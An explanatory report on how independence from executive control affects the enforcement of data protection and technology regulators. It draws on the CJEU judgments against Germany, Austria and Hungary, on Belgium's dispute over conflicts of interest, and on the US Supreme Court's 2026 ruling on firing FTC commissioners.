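# Independence of Technology Oversight Bodies from Executive Control and Its Effect on Enforcement

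## What independence from the executive means for a regulator

A technology oversight body is a public organisation that checks how companies and governments use data and technology. The most established kind is the data protection authority, which supervises and enforces a country's law on personal data. A newer kind is the AI safety institute, which tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without any power to punish. Governments create these bodies, fund them and often choose who runs them. Governments also hold large amounts of personal data in tax records, police files, health systems and border controls, so a data protection authority has to enforce the law against the state it is part of.

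The executive here means the head of state or government, the ministers, and the departments they direct. Data protection authorities oversee ministries as well as firms. Schütz (2022), in *Data Protection Authorities under the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, notes that a ministry that may face criticism or orders from an authority has a reason to want influence over it. Whether the ministry gets that influence depends on what the executive can do to the authority. Most regulators face a milder version of this problem; those for energy and finance, for example, mainly oversee firms.

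### What a data protection authority does

The most detailed international rules on these authorities are in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Every member state must have at least one authority. It handles complaints from the public, investigates on its own initiative, advises parliament and government on draft laws, and explains the rules to the organisations that must follow them. Its powers form a ladder, though it need not climb every rung:

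1. Investigate: demand information, audit the organisation's use of data, enter its premises and inspect its equipment.
2. Warn the organisation that something it plans to do would probably break the law.
3. Reprimand it for a violation that has already happened.
4. Order a change, such as correcting or erasing data, by a set date if necessary.
5. Restrict or ban the use of the data, temporarily or for good.
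6. Fine the organisation, in the most serious cases up to 4 percent of a company's annual turnover.

An authority can also bring a violation before the courts. "Enforcement" can mean any of these steps, from opening an investigation to referring a case for prosecution, so a count of enforcement actions is hard to interpret without knowing which steps it includes. The steps also affect governments and companies differently. A fine on a ministry mostly moves money between public accounts, but a ban on using a database can stop a government programme.

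Under the GDPR, a data protection authority's independence matters more in cases against the state than in cases against companies. If a company operates in several EU countries, their authorities cooperate on the case, but only the authority of its own country has jurisdiction over a public body that handles data in its public role. If that authority does not act against a ministry, no foreign authority can step in, and the case can proceed only if a citizen goes to court.

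### Whom the regulator faces, and two kinds of independence

A state actor is a body that the government controls, such as a ministry, an agency, a state-owned company or a police force that stores travellers' fingerprints at the border. An allied actor is a private company or person with contracts, ownership ties or political links to those in power, such as a software firm that runs a ministry's identity card database. Allied actors matter because a minister can lose a supplier or a donor if the regulator fines them. A regulator that is strict with foreign technology companies may still be timid with both groups.

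Formal independence is a body's legal protection from political control. The part that concerns the body's place in government is also called structural independence. Germany's federal data protection commissioner gained much of this protection in January 2016, when the office ceased to be under the interior minister's authority. Since then, according to the SGI Network's *Independent Supervisory Bodies*, it has been a separate federal authority subject only to parliament and the courts, and the standards for dismissing its head resemble those for a judge with lifetime tenure. Such standards are called removal protection, which means that the government can dismiss the head of a body only for stated reasons and by a set procedure.

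Actual independence is the degree to which a body decides without political influence in practice, whatever its statute provides. It is much harder to observe than formal independence, which a researcher can read off a statute by noting the length of the term, who appoints and dismisses, who can overturn decisions and where the money comes from. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) assess actual independence by signs such as how often people move between the agency and politics, how often officials and politicians are in contact, and how partisan the nominations are. Actual independence can be higher or lower than formal independence. On their measures, BaFin, the German financial regulator, was more independent in practice than on paper, while the opposite was true of its Swedish counterpart.

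Gilardi and Maggetti also split actual independence into two parts: a regulator must form its own view of what it wants, and it must be able to act on that view. A commissioner who receives no instructions but has absorbed the minister's outlook does not meet the first condition. They add that a regulator needs freedom from the firms it regulates as well as from politicians. A regulated firm with allies in government can put pressure on the regulator both directly and through those allies.

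### Greenleaf's twelve attributes and Article 52

Guidelines that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1990 were the first international text to require an independent authority, but they did not define independence. The EU's 1995 data protection directive required "complete independence" but also did not specify what that involved.

In 2001, the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, the regulators' worldwide association, set conditions for admitting new members. Its *Criteria and Rules for Credentials Committee and the Accreditation Principles* (2001) distinguished autonomy, the power to start and carry through an action without asking permission, from independence, the ability to work free of political interference and to withstand vested interests. The typical guarantees it listed included a fixed term, limited grounds for removal and the right to speak publicly.

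The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf later reviewed resolutions of this kind along with other international sources, and in 2012 drew twelve attributes of independence from them. Abdulrauf, in *Independence of data protection authorities in Africa*, lists them all. Five are common:

- A statute creates the authority, and not an order of the executive.
- The authority can investigate and report without direction or permission from any political or government body.
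- Its head serves a fixed term.
- The head can lose office only for defined reasons, such as inability, neglect of duty or serious misconduct, and with procedural safeguards.
- The authority reports directly to parliament, the public or both.

Seven are less common:

- Members have immunity from personal lawsuits over their official work.
- The legislature appoints them, and not the executive.
- Someone other than the executive determines the authority's resources.
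- Members must have stated qualifications.
- Members may not hold another position at the same time.
- The law excludes people from specified backgrounds that could cause a conflict of interest.
- Those affected can appeal to a court against the authority's decisions.

Article 52 of the GDPR, headed "Independence", has six paragraphs. Their wording draws heavily on three judgments that the EU Court of Justice issued against Germany, Austria and Hungary between 2010 and 2014.

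| Paragraph | What it requires | Counterpart in Greenleaf's list |
|---|---|---|
| 52(1) | The authority acts "with complete independence" | The general principle behind the whole list |
| 52(2) | Members stay free from external influence, direct or indirect, and neither seek nor take instructions from anybody | Investigating and reporting without direction |
| 52(3) | Members avoid any action incompatible with their duties and, while in office, any incompatible occupation, paid or unpaid | No other position at the same time |
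| 52(4) | The state provides the staff, technology, money, premises and infrastructure that the authority needs to do its work | Resources, in part: they must suffice, but the executive may still set them |
| 52(5) | The authority chooses its own staff, who work under the exclusive direction of its members | None |
| 52(6) | Financial control must not affect independence, and the authority has a separate, public annual budget, which may be part of the state budget | Resources, in part |

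Article 52 adopts two of the twelve attributes and part of another, and adds control over staff. The surrounding articles supply most of the rest. They require a basis in law, a term of at least four years, stated qualifications, a public annual report and access to the courts, and they allow dismissal only for serious misconduct or when a member no longer meets the conditions for the job. They do not require immunity from lawsuits or exclude anyone because of a past career. They also let the government appoint the members, as long as the procedure is transparent. Schütz sees an important gap in the regulation's lack of rules on how candidates are selected before the formal appointment and of any obligatory role for parliament. A minister may therefore be able to pick a compliant commissioner, even without the power to instruct or dismiss one.

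This text is nevertheless demanding by international standards. In *Policy Strategy Working Group 1* (2021), the Global Privacy Assembly, as the commissioners' conference is now called, compared ten international privacy frameworks, including the GDPR. Eight of the ten state explicitly that authorities must be independent or impartial, and six mention freedom from instructions. Only three deal with removal from office, two with the length of the term and two with the authority's budget. The Assembly left open whether the drafters thought these details unimportant or assumed they followed from the general requirement.

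A simpler explanation may be that governments negotiated most of the ten frameworks, and they have less reason than regulators to spell out the rules that would constrain governments most. Greenleaf found fixed terms and removal protection to be common, but he drew heavily on resolutions that regulators had written for themselves.

### From legal protection to outcomes

Anyone who claims that independence makes a regulator tougher on the government is relying on a chain with four links:

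legal protection → actual freedom from politics → different decisions → different outcomes

Legal protection can be missing even where a data protection law exists. A government may pass the law and never appoint the authority, as Abdulrauf notes of several African states. The protection may also last only as long as the parliamentary majority wants it, since a legislature that created an authority by statute can usually abolish it the same way.

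A regulator with legal protection may not be independent in practice. Its head may owe the job to the minister, or hope for a second term, which the GDPR lets each country allow or forbid. A regulator can also be independent in practice without much legal protection, for instance if it has been established for a long time. Strong legal protection combined with a political system in which several players can block a change is also associated with independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti report both patterns and conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

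A regulator that is free from political control may still make the same decisions as one that is not, because it may lack staff. When FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, interviewed 70 staff members of data protection authorities in all 27 member states in 2022 and 2023, some said they lacked the resources to open investigations on their own initiative. National law may also exempt the security services and other sensitive bodies from parts of the rules. Even an independent commissioner may never challenge a ministry if their style is reactive, relying on self-regulation, rather than active, relying on commands and sanctions. Schütz cites a 2011 comparison of the French and Italian authorities in which Righettini drew this distinction and attributed the difference mainly to leadership.

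Finally, a regulator's decisions may change without changing outcomes. A ministry can ignore an opinion, and FRA's interviewees described draft laws that went ahead without regard to their opinions. It can also contest an order in court for years, or ask parliament to legalise the practice the authority has just condemned. Citizens care whether the police stop misusing the database, and a published reprimand is only weak evidence that they have.

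Governments choose whether to grant independence, and one that tolerates criticism may be more willing both to protect its regulator in law and to obey it afterwards. Legal protection and obedience would then occur together even if the law had no effect. Studies of the law's effect have to separate these explanations, which they cannot do just by comparing total fines in countries with strong and weak statutes.

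### A regulator will not punish its master

The main argument for independence is that officials have little reason to rule against a minister's department when their boss, budget and next job all depend on that minister, and they have a lot to lose by doing so. Without being given an order, an official can guess what the minister would like and choose another target, a habit that the EU Court of Justice calls "prior compliance". This leaves no record, because no case is opened. Defenders of independence therefore want to remove the executive's means of control, not just forbid their misuse.

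When European governments opened telephone and electricity markets in which the state had owned the monopolist, private investors needed assurance that the state would not bias the rules against them. Gilardi and Maggetti describe independent regulators as one way for a government to make such a promise believable. A state that asks its citizens for fingerprints and medical records has to make a similar promise about its own conduct.

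The main argument against independence is that it gives power to an official whom no elected person controls. A data protection authority can halt a public programme that voters chose, and voters cannot remove the commissioner. Cate and colleagues, who support independence, concede part of this in *The intricacies of independence* (2011), an editorial that Abdulrauf quotes. They hold that total independence is "never possible, or even desirable" for any public authority, which must answer for what it does.

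An authority independent of the executive can still be accountable to others. Courts can review its decisions, parliament can read its reports and auditors can check its accounts. Greenleaf, quoted by the Global Privacy Assembly, argues that appeals to a political body make an authority less independent, while appeals to a court on questions of proper procedure protect it from improper pressure and from its own "unchecked caprice".

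A court can strike down an unlawful fine, but it is much less able to correct an authority that spends its year on petty complaints and ignores a national surveillance system, because poor priorities are seldom illegal. Where a regulator mainly sets priorities or writes rules, the democratic objection to independence keeps much of its force, and some guidance from elected politicians is easy to defend. The objection is weakest when the authority has to decide whether a ministry broke the law, because a minister who controlled the authority would be supervising the body that judges the minister's own ministry.

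## Control by instruction, supervision and place in government

A ministry can steer a regulator without dismissing anyone. Public administration gives it several everyday means of doing so:

- Instructions. The minister tells the authority to open a case, drop one or read the law in a certain way, and the officials have to obey.
- Review. The authority decides for itself, but the ministry can then annul the decision or replace it. Some reviews cover only whether a decision was lawful, others also whether it was sensible.
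- Shared staff and offices. The authority's investigators are employees of the ministry, which rates their work and controls their promotion.
- Information. The ministry has a right to know what the authority is working on, including any case against the ministry itself.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) examined these means of control in two cases, against Germany in 2010 and Austria in 2012. Both concerned the 1995 data protection directive, which required supervisory authorities to act "with complete independence" but did not define the phrase. The European Commission, which enforces EU law against member states, brought both cases. In such proceedings it first sends a letter of formal notice, then a "reasoned opinion" that sets out the breach, and sues if the state does not comply.

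### State scrutiny in Germany

German law treated government data and company data separately. A federal commissioner and a commissioner in each Land, or regional state, supervised public bodies. These commissioners answered only to their parliaments, and the bodies they supervised could not normally instruct them. Supervision of companies, and of public enterprises that competed on the market, was organised differently in each Land, but every Land placed it under "state scrutiny", which allowed the Land government or an office under it to intervene in the supervisory authority's decisions.

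The lawsuit concerned only government scrutiny of how authorities supervise companies and public enterprises. It still matters for enforcement against the state, because a government often has a stake in how companies use data. The CJEU gave examples in *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany* (2010). The government may be a company's partner or customer in the project the authority is examining. Its tax office or police may want access to the company's database. It may also want to protect a company that is important to the regional economy.

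Germany argued that the authorities needed independence only from those they supervised. It saw state scrutiny as the administration's way of checking itself, not as an outside influence. The Commission argued that the authorities had to be free from every influence, including other public offices. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, joined the case on the Commission's side.

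The Court agreed with the Commission. Its reasoning had six steps:

1. An independent public body normally acts freely, without instructions or pressure. The word "complete" extends this to indirect influence, and nothing in the directive limits it to influence from supervised companies.
2. Independence exists to protect the people whom the authority's decisions affect, not to give its officials a special status. The authority has to balance privacy against the free movement of data, and to do that impartially it must be free from the state's influence as well as from that of companies.
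3. EU law forbids the EDPS to seek or take instructions. The directive rests on the same concept, so national authorities must be free from instructions too.
4. State scrutiny of any kind allows a government to influence an authority's decisions, or to cancel and replace them.
5. The officials who exercise the scrutiny work under a government that may have its own interest in the case, so they may not be objective.
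6. The "mere risk" of political influence is enough to hinder the authority's independent work.

The Court accepted that German scrutiny aimed only to keep the authorities within the law. Because of the sixth step, that aim was no defence, and the Commission did not have to show that any Land had misused its power.

### How prior compliance works

The Court gave two reasons why a risk is enough. The better known, which it covered in one sentence, is "prior compliance", meaning that an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to fit the past practice of the office that reviews them.

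Suppose a Land ministry has annulled two of the authority's orders against a hospital company that runs clinics for the Land. Knowing this, the lawyers who draft the next order may leave out a ban on using patient records, settle for a reprimand, or spend the month on a different company, without being told to. They may regard this as a sensible use of scarce time, since an annulled order protects no patient. Only two interventions will appear in the ministry's files, although its influence reached many more decisions.

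A low number of interventions is therefore hard to interpret. If a ministry has not annulled any of an authority's decisions for ten years, it may have chosen not to interfere, or the authority may have stopped making decisions the ministry would object to.

The Court also reasoned that the authorities must remain "above any suspicion of partiality", whether or not government control changes their decisions. A citizen who complains about a government contractor has grounds to distrust a ruling that the government could have replaced, even if the officials who made it never thought about the government. The judgment would therefore stand even if prior compliance turned out to be rare.

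### Germany's appeal to democracy

Germany's most serious defence was that democracy requires ministers to control the administration. Voters elect a parliament, the government answers to parliament, and officials follow the government's instructions. A data protection authority can ban a company from using data, which interferes with that company's rights. Germany argued that if no minister can review the ban, nobody who answers to parliament is responsible for it.

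The Court agreed that democracy is a principle of EU law and that it had to interpret the directive accordingly. But it found that democracy does not require every public body to answer to a minister. Germany itself had independent administrative bodies, which had to obey the law and whose decisions the courts could review. The Court called a complete absence of parliamentary influence "inconceivable". It said that the legislature could define the authority's powers and require reports, and that parliament or the government could appoint the authority's management.

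Germany also argued that the EU should respect a system that had worked for almost 30 years and had served as a model abroad. The Court replied that its reading went no further than necessary to achieve the aims of the EC Treaty, on which the directive was based.

Some commentators thought the Court had gone too far. The EU law scholar Peers (2014) summarises the ruling as a finding that Germany provided for "too much parliamentary accountability". This summary fits Germany's theory that parliament controls officials through ministers, but the power the Court struck down belonged to governments. *The Independence Illusion*, a comment published by Britain's Society for Computers and Law, objects that even judges are not completely independent, since someone, probably the state, would have to step in if a judge slept through closing arguments. The Commission itself had described the German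 oversight as a check that supervision was rational, lawful and proportionate, and the comment considers such a check necessary in a democracy.

The example of the sleeping judge supports having some procedure for dealing with misconduct. German scrutiny went further than the example justifies, because it allowed governments to do the equivalent of replacing the judge's verdict.

A harder problem for the Court is that it allowed the government to appoint an authority's management. A commissioner who hopes for a second term has as much reason for prior compliance as one who fears an annulment, and the Court did not explain why it accepted only the first risk. One possible answer is that somebody has to appoint commissioners, but ministers do not need the power to annul commissioners' decisions.

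### Austria's commission inside the Chancellery

Austria seemed to have a stronger defence because its law already made all six part-time members of its Data Protection Commission (Datenschutzkommission, or DSK) independent and free from instructions of any kind. The Federal President appointed them for five years on the government's proposal. Professional bodies, the Länder and the president of the Supreme Court put forward five of them, and the sixth had to be a lawyer from the federal administration.

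The Commission objected to how the DSK ran from day to day. The DSK's internal rules required the "managing member", who handled its regular business, to be the federal official. The Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department, provided its office and staff. The Chancellor had the right to be informed at any time about all aspects of the DSK's work.

Austria replied that the DSK was independent enough to count as a court under EU law, and so independent enough to be a data protection authority. In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the CJEU rejected the comparison because "complete independence" had its own meaning in the directive. Advocate General Ján Mazák, the Court's adviser in the case, had recommended rejecting it. Mazák (2012), in *European Commission v Republic of Austria*, conceded that a body might therefore be independent enough to be a court but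 not to supervise data protection, and called this unavoidable.

The CJEU described the ban on instructions as "an essential condition", but not a sufficient one, because the executive could still influence the DSK indirectly. The court found that each of the three arrangements made such influence possible.

The managing member still had a superior in the civil service. Austrian law allowed that superior to guide officials, correct their faults and promote them according to performance. The Court thought it conceivable that an official who wanted a good evaluation would comply in advance with the superior's wishes. Austria argued that the post did not have to go to someone from the Chancellery, though it always had, and that the DSK itself had written the rule governing the post. The Court held that any federal superior posed the same problem. It also held that the state had to guarantee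 independence by law, which means a regulator cannot give up its independence through its own rules.

The Chancellery employed and supervised the DSK's staff. Austria argued that the staff only carried out the members' decisions, but Mazák found this argument "somewhat feeble". The Court observed that part-time members with a heavy workload depend on their staff. Staff who summarise a complaint and propose an outcome strongly influence the decision before any member sees the case. The DSK also had to supervise the Chancellery, so its staff could be handling complaints against their own employer.

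The Chancellor's right to information was unconditional and unlimited. Austria defended it as a constitutional minimum that linked independent bodies to parliament without giving the Chancellor a say in their work. The Court found that the right could still expose the DSK to indirect influence. Mazák had added that the DSK supervised the Chancellor too. Under such a rule, investigators know that the head of a supervised department can learn about an investigation while it is in progress.

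Freedom from instructions was not enough because it leaves the executive in charge of careers, staff and information, all of which can affect a decision without a command. Prior compliance also took a different form here than in Germany, where an authority might anticipate that the government would cancel its decision. An Austrian official might instead anticipate a poor evaluation, so removing the government's power over decisions would solve the problem only in Germany.

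The Court said that Austria could include the authority's budget in a ministry's, as long as the allocation of money and staff did not compromise the authority's independence. (The GDPR later required a separate budget.) Mazák likewise denied that "complete" meant independence in every conceivable respect, and preferred to ask in each case whether an arrangement could influence the authority.

### An effect the Court presumed

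Neither judgment identifies a decision that political influence changed. The Court chose to rely on what "could" happen, what was "conceivable" and what carried "a risk". According to SCL's comment, the Advocate General in the German case thought the Commission had to establish that oversight had such effects. Germany also offered no measurements when it called its system effective.

The presumption is reasonable as a rule for designing institutions. Prior compliance leaves almost no evidence, so requiring proof of it would protect the arrangements in which it is most effective. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company does not hear its case, and nobody has to prove that the shares would have changed the verdict.

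The judgments are much weaker evidence that independence leads to tougher enforcement. They describe how dependence could make a regulator more lenient, but they do not show how often this happens or how many cases it affects.

In Germany's divided system, independent commissioners dealt mainly with public bodies, and the authorities under scrutiny dealt mainly with companies. A difference in their enforcement records could therefore reflect their targets rather than the scrutiny. Comparing one authority's decisions against the same kinds of company before and after scrutiny ended would be more informative, allowing for changes in its staff and powers.

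Alexander Balthasar criticised the two judgments on other grounds, but in *'Complete Independence' of National Data Protection Supervisory Authorities – Second Try* (2013) he finds the Austrian ruling "far more moderate" than the German one and welcomes it as a step towards a fair balance between independence and the coherence of the state. The Court's tolerance of a ministry budget supports this reading. So does its emphasis on the unlimited scope of the Chancellor's right to information, which suggests that a narrower right might survive. But the Austrian ruling is stricter in another respect, because the Court condemned ties that gave the executive no formal say in decisions, whereas the German government could overturn them.

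Balthasar's main remaining complaint is that the Court seems to require more independence from data protection authorities than from judges, even though judges review the authorities' decisions. Austria had similarly noted that its justice ministry had a comparable right to information about the ordinary courts. Mazák dismissed this as irrelevant because the directive had its own standard. That settles the legal question, but it does not explain why a promotion should tempt a data protection official more than a judge. One difference is that an authority also chooses which cases to open, so it can favour the government by doing nothing, whereas a judge has to rule on the cases others bring.

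Balthasar also observes that nothing in the Court's reasoning is specific to data protection. It would apply to any regulator, and especially to any body that protects fundamental rights.

### Reform in Germany and Austria

The Commission sent its first letters to both countries on 5 July 2005. It obtained a judgment against Germany almost five years later and one against Austria after more than seven years. Germany did not comply with its judgment at once, and in April 2011 the Commission announced that it had formally asked Germany to carry out the ruling. The privacy blogger Dissent (2011) reposted the announcement in *European Commission requests Germany to ensure independence of data supervisory authority*.

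The German Länder ended state scrutiny of their data protection authorities, and all except Bavaria now have a single commissioner for public bodies and companies. Austria replaced its Data Protection Commission (DSK) with a new authority in January 2014.

Germany's federal commissioner stayed under the interior minister's authority until January 2016. The lawsuit had not covered this office, and the Court had described it as normally free from instruction by the bodies it supervised. The EDPS (2010), however, read the German ruling more broadly, concluding that an authority must not be part of government because the government may itself be an interested party. The federal office fell short of that standard for almost six years after the ruling.

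### Belgium's members with government jobs

Belgium tested the GDPR's new ban on incompatible jobs soon after the regulation replaced the directive. Its Data Protection Authority had full-time directors and part-time "external" members, who voted on enforcement cases in its Litigation Chamber or on opinions about draft laws in its Knowledge Centre. Parliament appointed them, and some also worked for the government.

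The Commission sent Belgium a letter of formal notice on 9 June 2021. The IAPP (2021), an association of privacy professionals, reported that complaints had named four members with public functions, two of whom had already resigned. The Belgian parliament's legal service had also found a clear risk of conflicts of interest.

The European Commission (2021) was not satisfied with Belgium's reply and issued a reasoned opinion in November. It objected that some members reported to a management committee that depended on the government, had taken part in government COVID-19 contact-tracing projects, or sat on the Information Security Committee, a state body.

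The best-known of them was Frank Robben, a senior civil servant and external member of the Knowledge Centre. According to the IT magazine Computable, he headed Smals, an organisation that builds public IT systems, and was involved in the state's e-health platform and the technology behind contact tracing. The Knowledge Centre had to assess the privacy of such projects, which, the magazine remarked, made Robben both judge and advocate. His resignation letter of 7 February 2022 is on record with the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. He said the aim was to spare Belgium a court case, and the Commission did not sue.

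Austria's government controlled the DSK's staff by statute, whereas Belgium's government influenced the members through their other jobs. Belgium's parliament chose those members, which is one of the safeguards on Greenleaf's list. Mazák had warned in 2012 that employers could influence part-time members just as the Chancellery could influence the managing member.

Unlike the earlier cases, the Belgian one includes an insider's claim that ties to government changed the authority's conduct. Alexandra Jaspar, a director who resigned during the dispute, said that chairman David Stevens's close contacts with members of the government made the authority more lenient with government agencies, according to The Brussels Times, in *Belgium’s Data Protection Authority director Alexandra Jaspar resigns amid questioning*. This is an allegation from one side of a bitter internal conflict, not a comparison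 of decisions, but it describes the effect that the Court had presumed.

### Pressure from parliament

In January 2022, while the Commission's case was still open, the Belgian government approved a draft law to reorganise the authority. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2022), in which the national authorities cooperate, wrote to Belgium's leaders about it in April. The draft would have ended the external members' terms early, added grounds for dismissal, and required parliament to approve the authority's strategic plan and internal rules. A separate proposal would have made the authority use a shared service centre for personnel, IT, information security, finance and procurement. The Board thought this might conflict with the GDPR's rule that an authority has its own staff under its exclusive direction. The proposal would have created a milder form of the dependence on shared services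 that the Court had criticised in Austria.

The authority itself objected more sharply in its *Opinion on preliminary draft law amending the Act of 3 December 2017* (2022), arguing that EU law had deliberately placed it at a distance from elected representatives as well as the executive because it must protect rights even when a majority disagrees. It accepted that parliament could appoint its members and require reports after the event, but rejected parliamentary approval of its priorities, noting that the GDPR gave it 21 tasks and that it could not pursue them all with equal intensity. It warned that a body that needed parliament's approval for its plans and its members' second terms would gradually fall into "anticipated obedience" to the current majority.

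This applies the idea of prior compliance to parliament, which is a small extension in a parliamentary system because the government usually commands the majority. A ministry that is not allowed to approve the regulator's plan could ask its party colleagues in parliament to change it. However, the authority was defending its own autonomy, and the limits it set out were stricter than anything the CJEU had said in 2010. The Board was more cautious and only questioned how more parliamentary oversight could be reconciled with freedom from external influence.

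The draft law also required the Belgian Data Protection Authority to weigh data protection against other fundamental rights, which the authority saw as an attempt to instruct it by statute. It relied on a later case in which the Commission had challenged Germany's control of its energy regulators, and in which Pitruzzella (2021), in *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany*, again had to address the principle of democracy. The authority read the resulting judgment as barring political bodies from interfering with such regulators, even by passing substantive laws. If that reading also holds for data protection, it narrows the Court's 2010 assurance that the legislature may define an authority's powers.

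The Board noted in its letter that the dispute over the external members was "now resolved". Belgium dismissed two of the authority's top officials in July 2022, and the Commission opened a new case in January 2023 because the two had no access to judicial review, as Belga News Agency reported in *European Commission launches three new infringement proceedings against Belgium*.

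## Control by dismissal and abolition

A minister who cannot instruct a regulator or overturn its decisions may still be able to dismiss its head. The threat of dismissal mainly influences the behavior of officials who remain in office.

Suppose a data protection commissioner has four years left in a post that pays €100,000 a year, and finds that the police run an unlawful database. The commissioner can ban the database or publish a reprimand, and guesses that the risk of dismissal is 20 percent after a ban and 2 percent after a reprimand. The ban then costs €80,000 in expected salary, which is €72,000 more than the reprimand, even if the government does nothing. The commissioner may still choose the ban, out of respect for the law or because other employers would pay as much.

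A commissioner who expects to be fired for enforcing the law may hold back, even if the government has no such plan. Dismissing one official can make every other regulator in the country fear the same, so the government may not need to fire a second. Legal protection against removal reduces this fear. A minister who can dismiss a commissioner only for one of a few listed reasons, and must prove that reason and defend it in court, will struggle to fire someone for banning a database.

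Fear of dismissal can make a regulator harsher as well as more lenient. If the government wants a hostile newspaper or a foreign technology company punished, a regulator who fears dismissal has a reason to treat it more harshly than the evidence justifies. Total fines could therefore rise under a regulator whom the executive can fire, and the influence would show only in the choice of targets. Case files rarely record such motives, which is one reason researchers have surveyed US agency executives about political influence.

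The EU and the United States now have opposite rules on dismissing regulators. A government in the EU may not end a data protection commissioner's term early, even by replacing the office, while the US President may fire the heads of an agency that enforces the law against companies, and Congress may not prevent it.

### Hungary replaces its supervisor

András Jóri began a six-year term as Hungary's data protection supervisor on 29 September 2008. Parliament could remove him early only by a two-thirds vote and only on a few grounds, such as a conflict of interest, a long failure to do the job, a false declaration of assets or a criminal conviction.

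Parliament ended Jóri's term without using this procedure, through a transitional provision that took effect with Hungary's new constitution on 1 January 2012. He lost two years and nine months of his term. A new National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information replaced his office. On the Prime Minister's proposal, the President appointed Attila Péterfalvi to head it for nine years, and under him it later investigated the state's use of spyware. The parliamentary majority was large enough to adopt a constitution, so it presumably had the votes to remove Jóri under the old rules, but replacing the office let it end his term without the ground for dismissal that those rules required.

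The European Commission sent its first letter on 17 January 2012 and sued in June. By then Hungary had amended the rules for dismissing the new authority's head, which in the Commission's view had offered too many grounds and given the President and Prime Minister a role. That left the early end of Jóri's term. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Hungary* (2014) records four main lines of defence:

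- The directive protects the way an authority works, not the person who runs it. If nobody instructs the authority, a change of head before the end of a term matters little.
- Member states may choose the structure of their authority and the length of the term. A new constitutional model is therefore an objective reason to end the old office.
- Jóri had disagreed with the new model and had said that he would not accept the new post.
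- If fear of losing a post compromises independence, so does hope of a second term or of another public office. The Commission's argument would therefore forbid reappointment as well.

The Court rejected the defence, repeating from the Austrian case that freedom from instructions is essential to independence but not sufficient. If a state could end a term in breach of its own rules, the authority would be under that threat throughout the term and might comply with the state's wishes in advance. "Complete independence" therefore includes the right to serve the full term unless one of the legal grounds for removal applies. None applied to Jóri, who had not formally resigned.

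The Court accepted that Hungary could redesign its authority, but it had to let the incumbent, Jóri, finish his term. The old and new bodies had essentially the same tasks, and the new one had taken over Jóri's open files, so a change of model could not justify removing him.

The ruling closes a loophole, since protection from removal is worth little if a government can abolish the post and create a similar one. But it mostly enforced protections that Hungary had already written into its own law. It would have constrained a state less if that state's law had neither set a fixed term nor limited the grounds for dismissal. The GDPR later filled part of that gap by setting a minimum term and limiting dismissal.

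The Court did not answer Hungary's point about second terms, and its German judgment has the same weakness. Jóri could have stood for re-election once, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, whose tenure the Court treated as a model, can also serve again. One difference between reappointment and dismissal is that reappointment comes up on a known date, whereas a government that is free to dismiss an official can respond the day after an unwelcome decision. This difference shrinks in the last year of a term.

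The judgment also does not mention what Jóri was investigating when he lost his post. The Court did not need this information because it based its decision on the threat to any supervisor's independence. The case therefore establishes that Hungary violated the protection of his office, but not that it did so to stop a particular inquiry.

Jóri did not get his post back. In proceedings of this kind the Court can only declare a breach, and the state must then work out how to comply. Hungary argued that it could comply only by dismissing Péterfalvi early, which would repeat the breach. The Court replied that this was a matter for the compliance stage, and it refused Hungary's request to shield Péterfalvi's term from the effects of the judgment. Péterfalvi nevertheless stayed in office. The judgment came on 8 April 2014, less than six months before Jóri's term would have expired, so the government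 had its chosen official in place for almost the whole period in dispute despite losing the case.

### The President fires two trade commissioners

The United States has no general data protection authority. The closest federal equivalent is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, including rules on children's data. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Its founding statute of 1914 allowed the President to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

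In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired both Democratic commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, which left two Republicans. He cited none of the three legal grounds for removal and told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which followed *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision that upheld the same removal clause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that result by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

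Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one President and requires him to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. Roberts reasoned that a President needs officers to help him do this, and that he must be able to dismiss those he no longer trusts because they use his power and he answers for what they do. Roberts found the same view in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a fired postmaster.

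*Humphrey's* had exempted the FTC on the theory that it exercised no executive power and only assisted Congress and the courts. Roberts called this description of the agency "almost fictional". Under about 80 statutes, the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in court. The majority held that all of this is executive power, and it overruled what later decisions had left of *Humphrey's*.

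### The argument from accountability

The argument from constitutional history rests on an appeal to democracy like the one Germany made in the 2010 case. When officials use power badly, voters need to know whom to blame and vote out, and they do know if the President controls every agency. If commissioners serve for seven years and the President cannot remove them, the President can blame the commission for a failure, the commission can blame its statute, and nobody loses an election over it. Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that divided executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

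An agency that the President does not control is still subject to politics because it depends on Congress for its money and powers. The majority expects an agency without presidential oversight to become more obedient to Congress. Roberts cites a 2001 article in support by Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now one of the three dissenting justices.

The majority also treats deciding how aggressively to enforce the law as central to executive power. This includes setting priorities, where the democratic objection to independence is strongest.

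The 1935 case also shows that a long, secure term can protect a lax commissioner as well as a strict one. William Humphrey, the commissioner whom President Franklin Roosevelt fired, had described his own agency as "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". Removal protection therefore favoured an opponent of regulation over a newly elected president who disagreed with him.

The accountability argument is weakest when the suspect is the government or an ally, since voters can punish a President for blocking an investigation only if they find out about it. The FTC mainly polices companies, so the Court did not face the most serious version of this problem in *Slaughter*. But the rule depends on the kind of power an official exercises, regardless of whom the official investigates.

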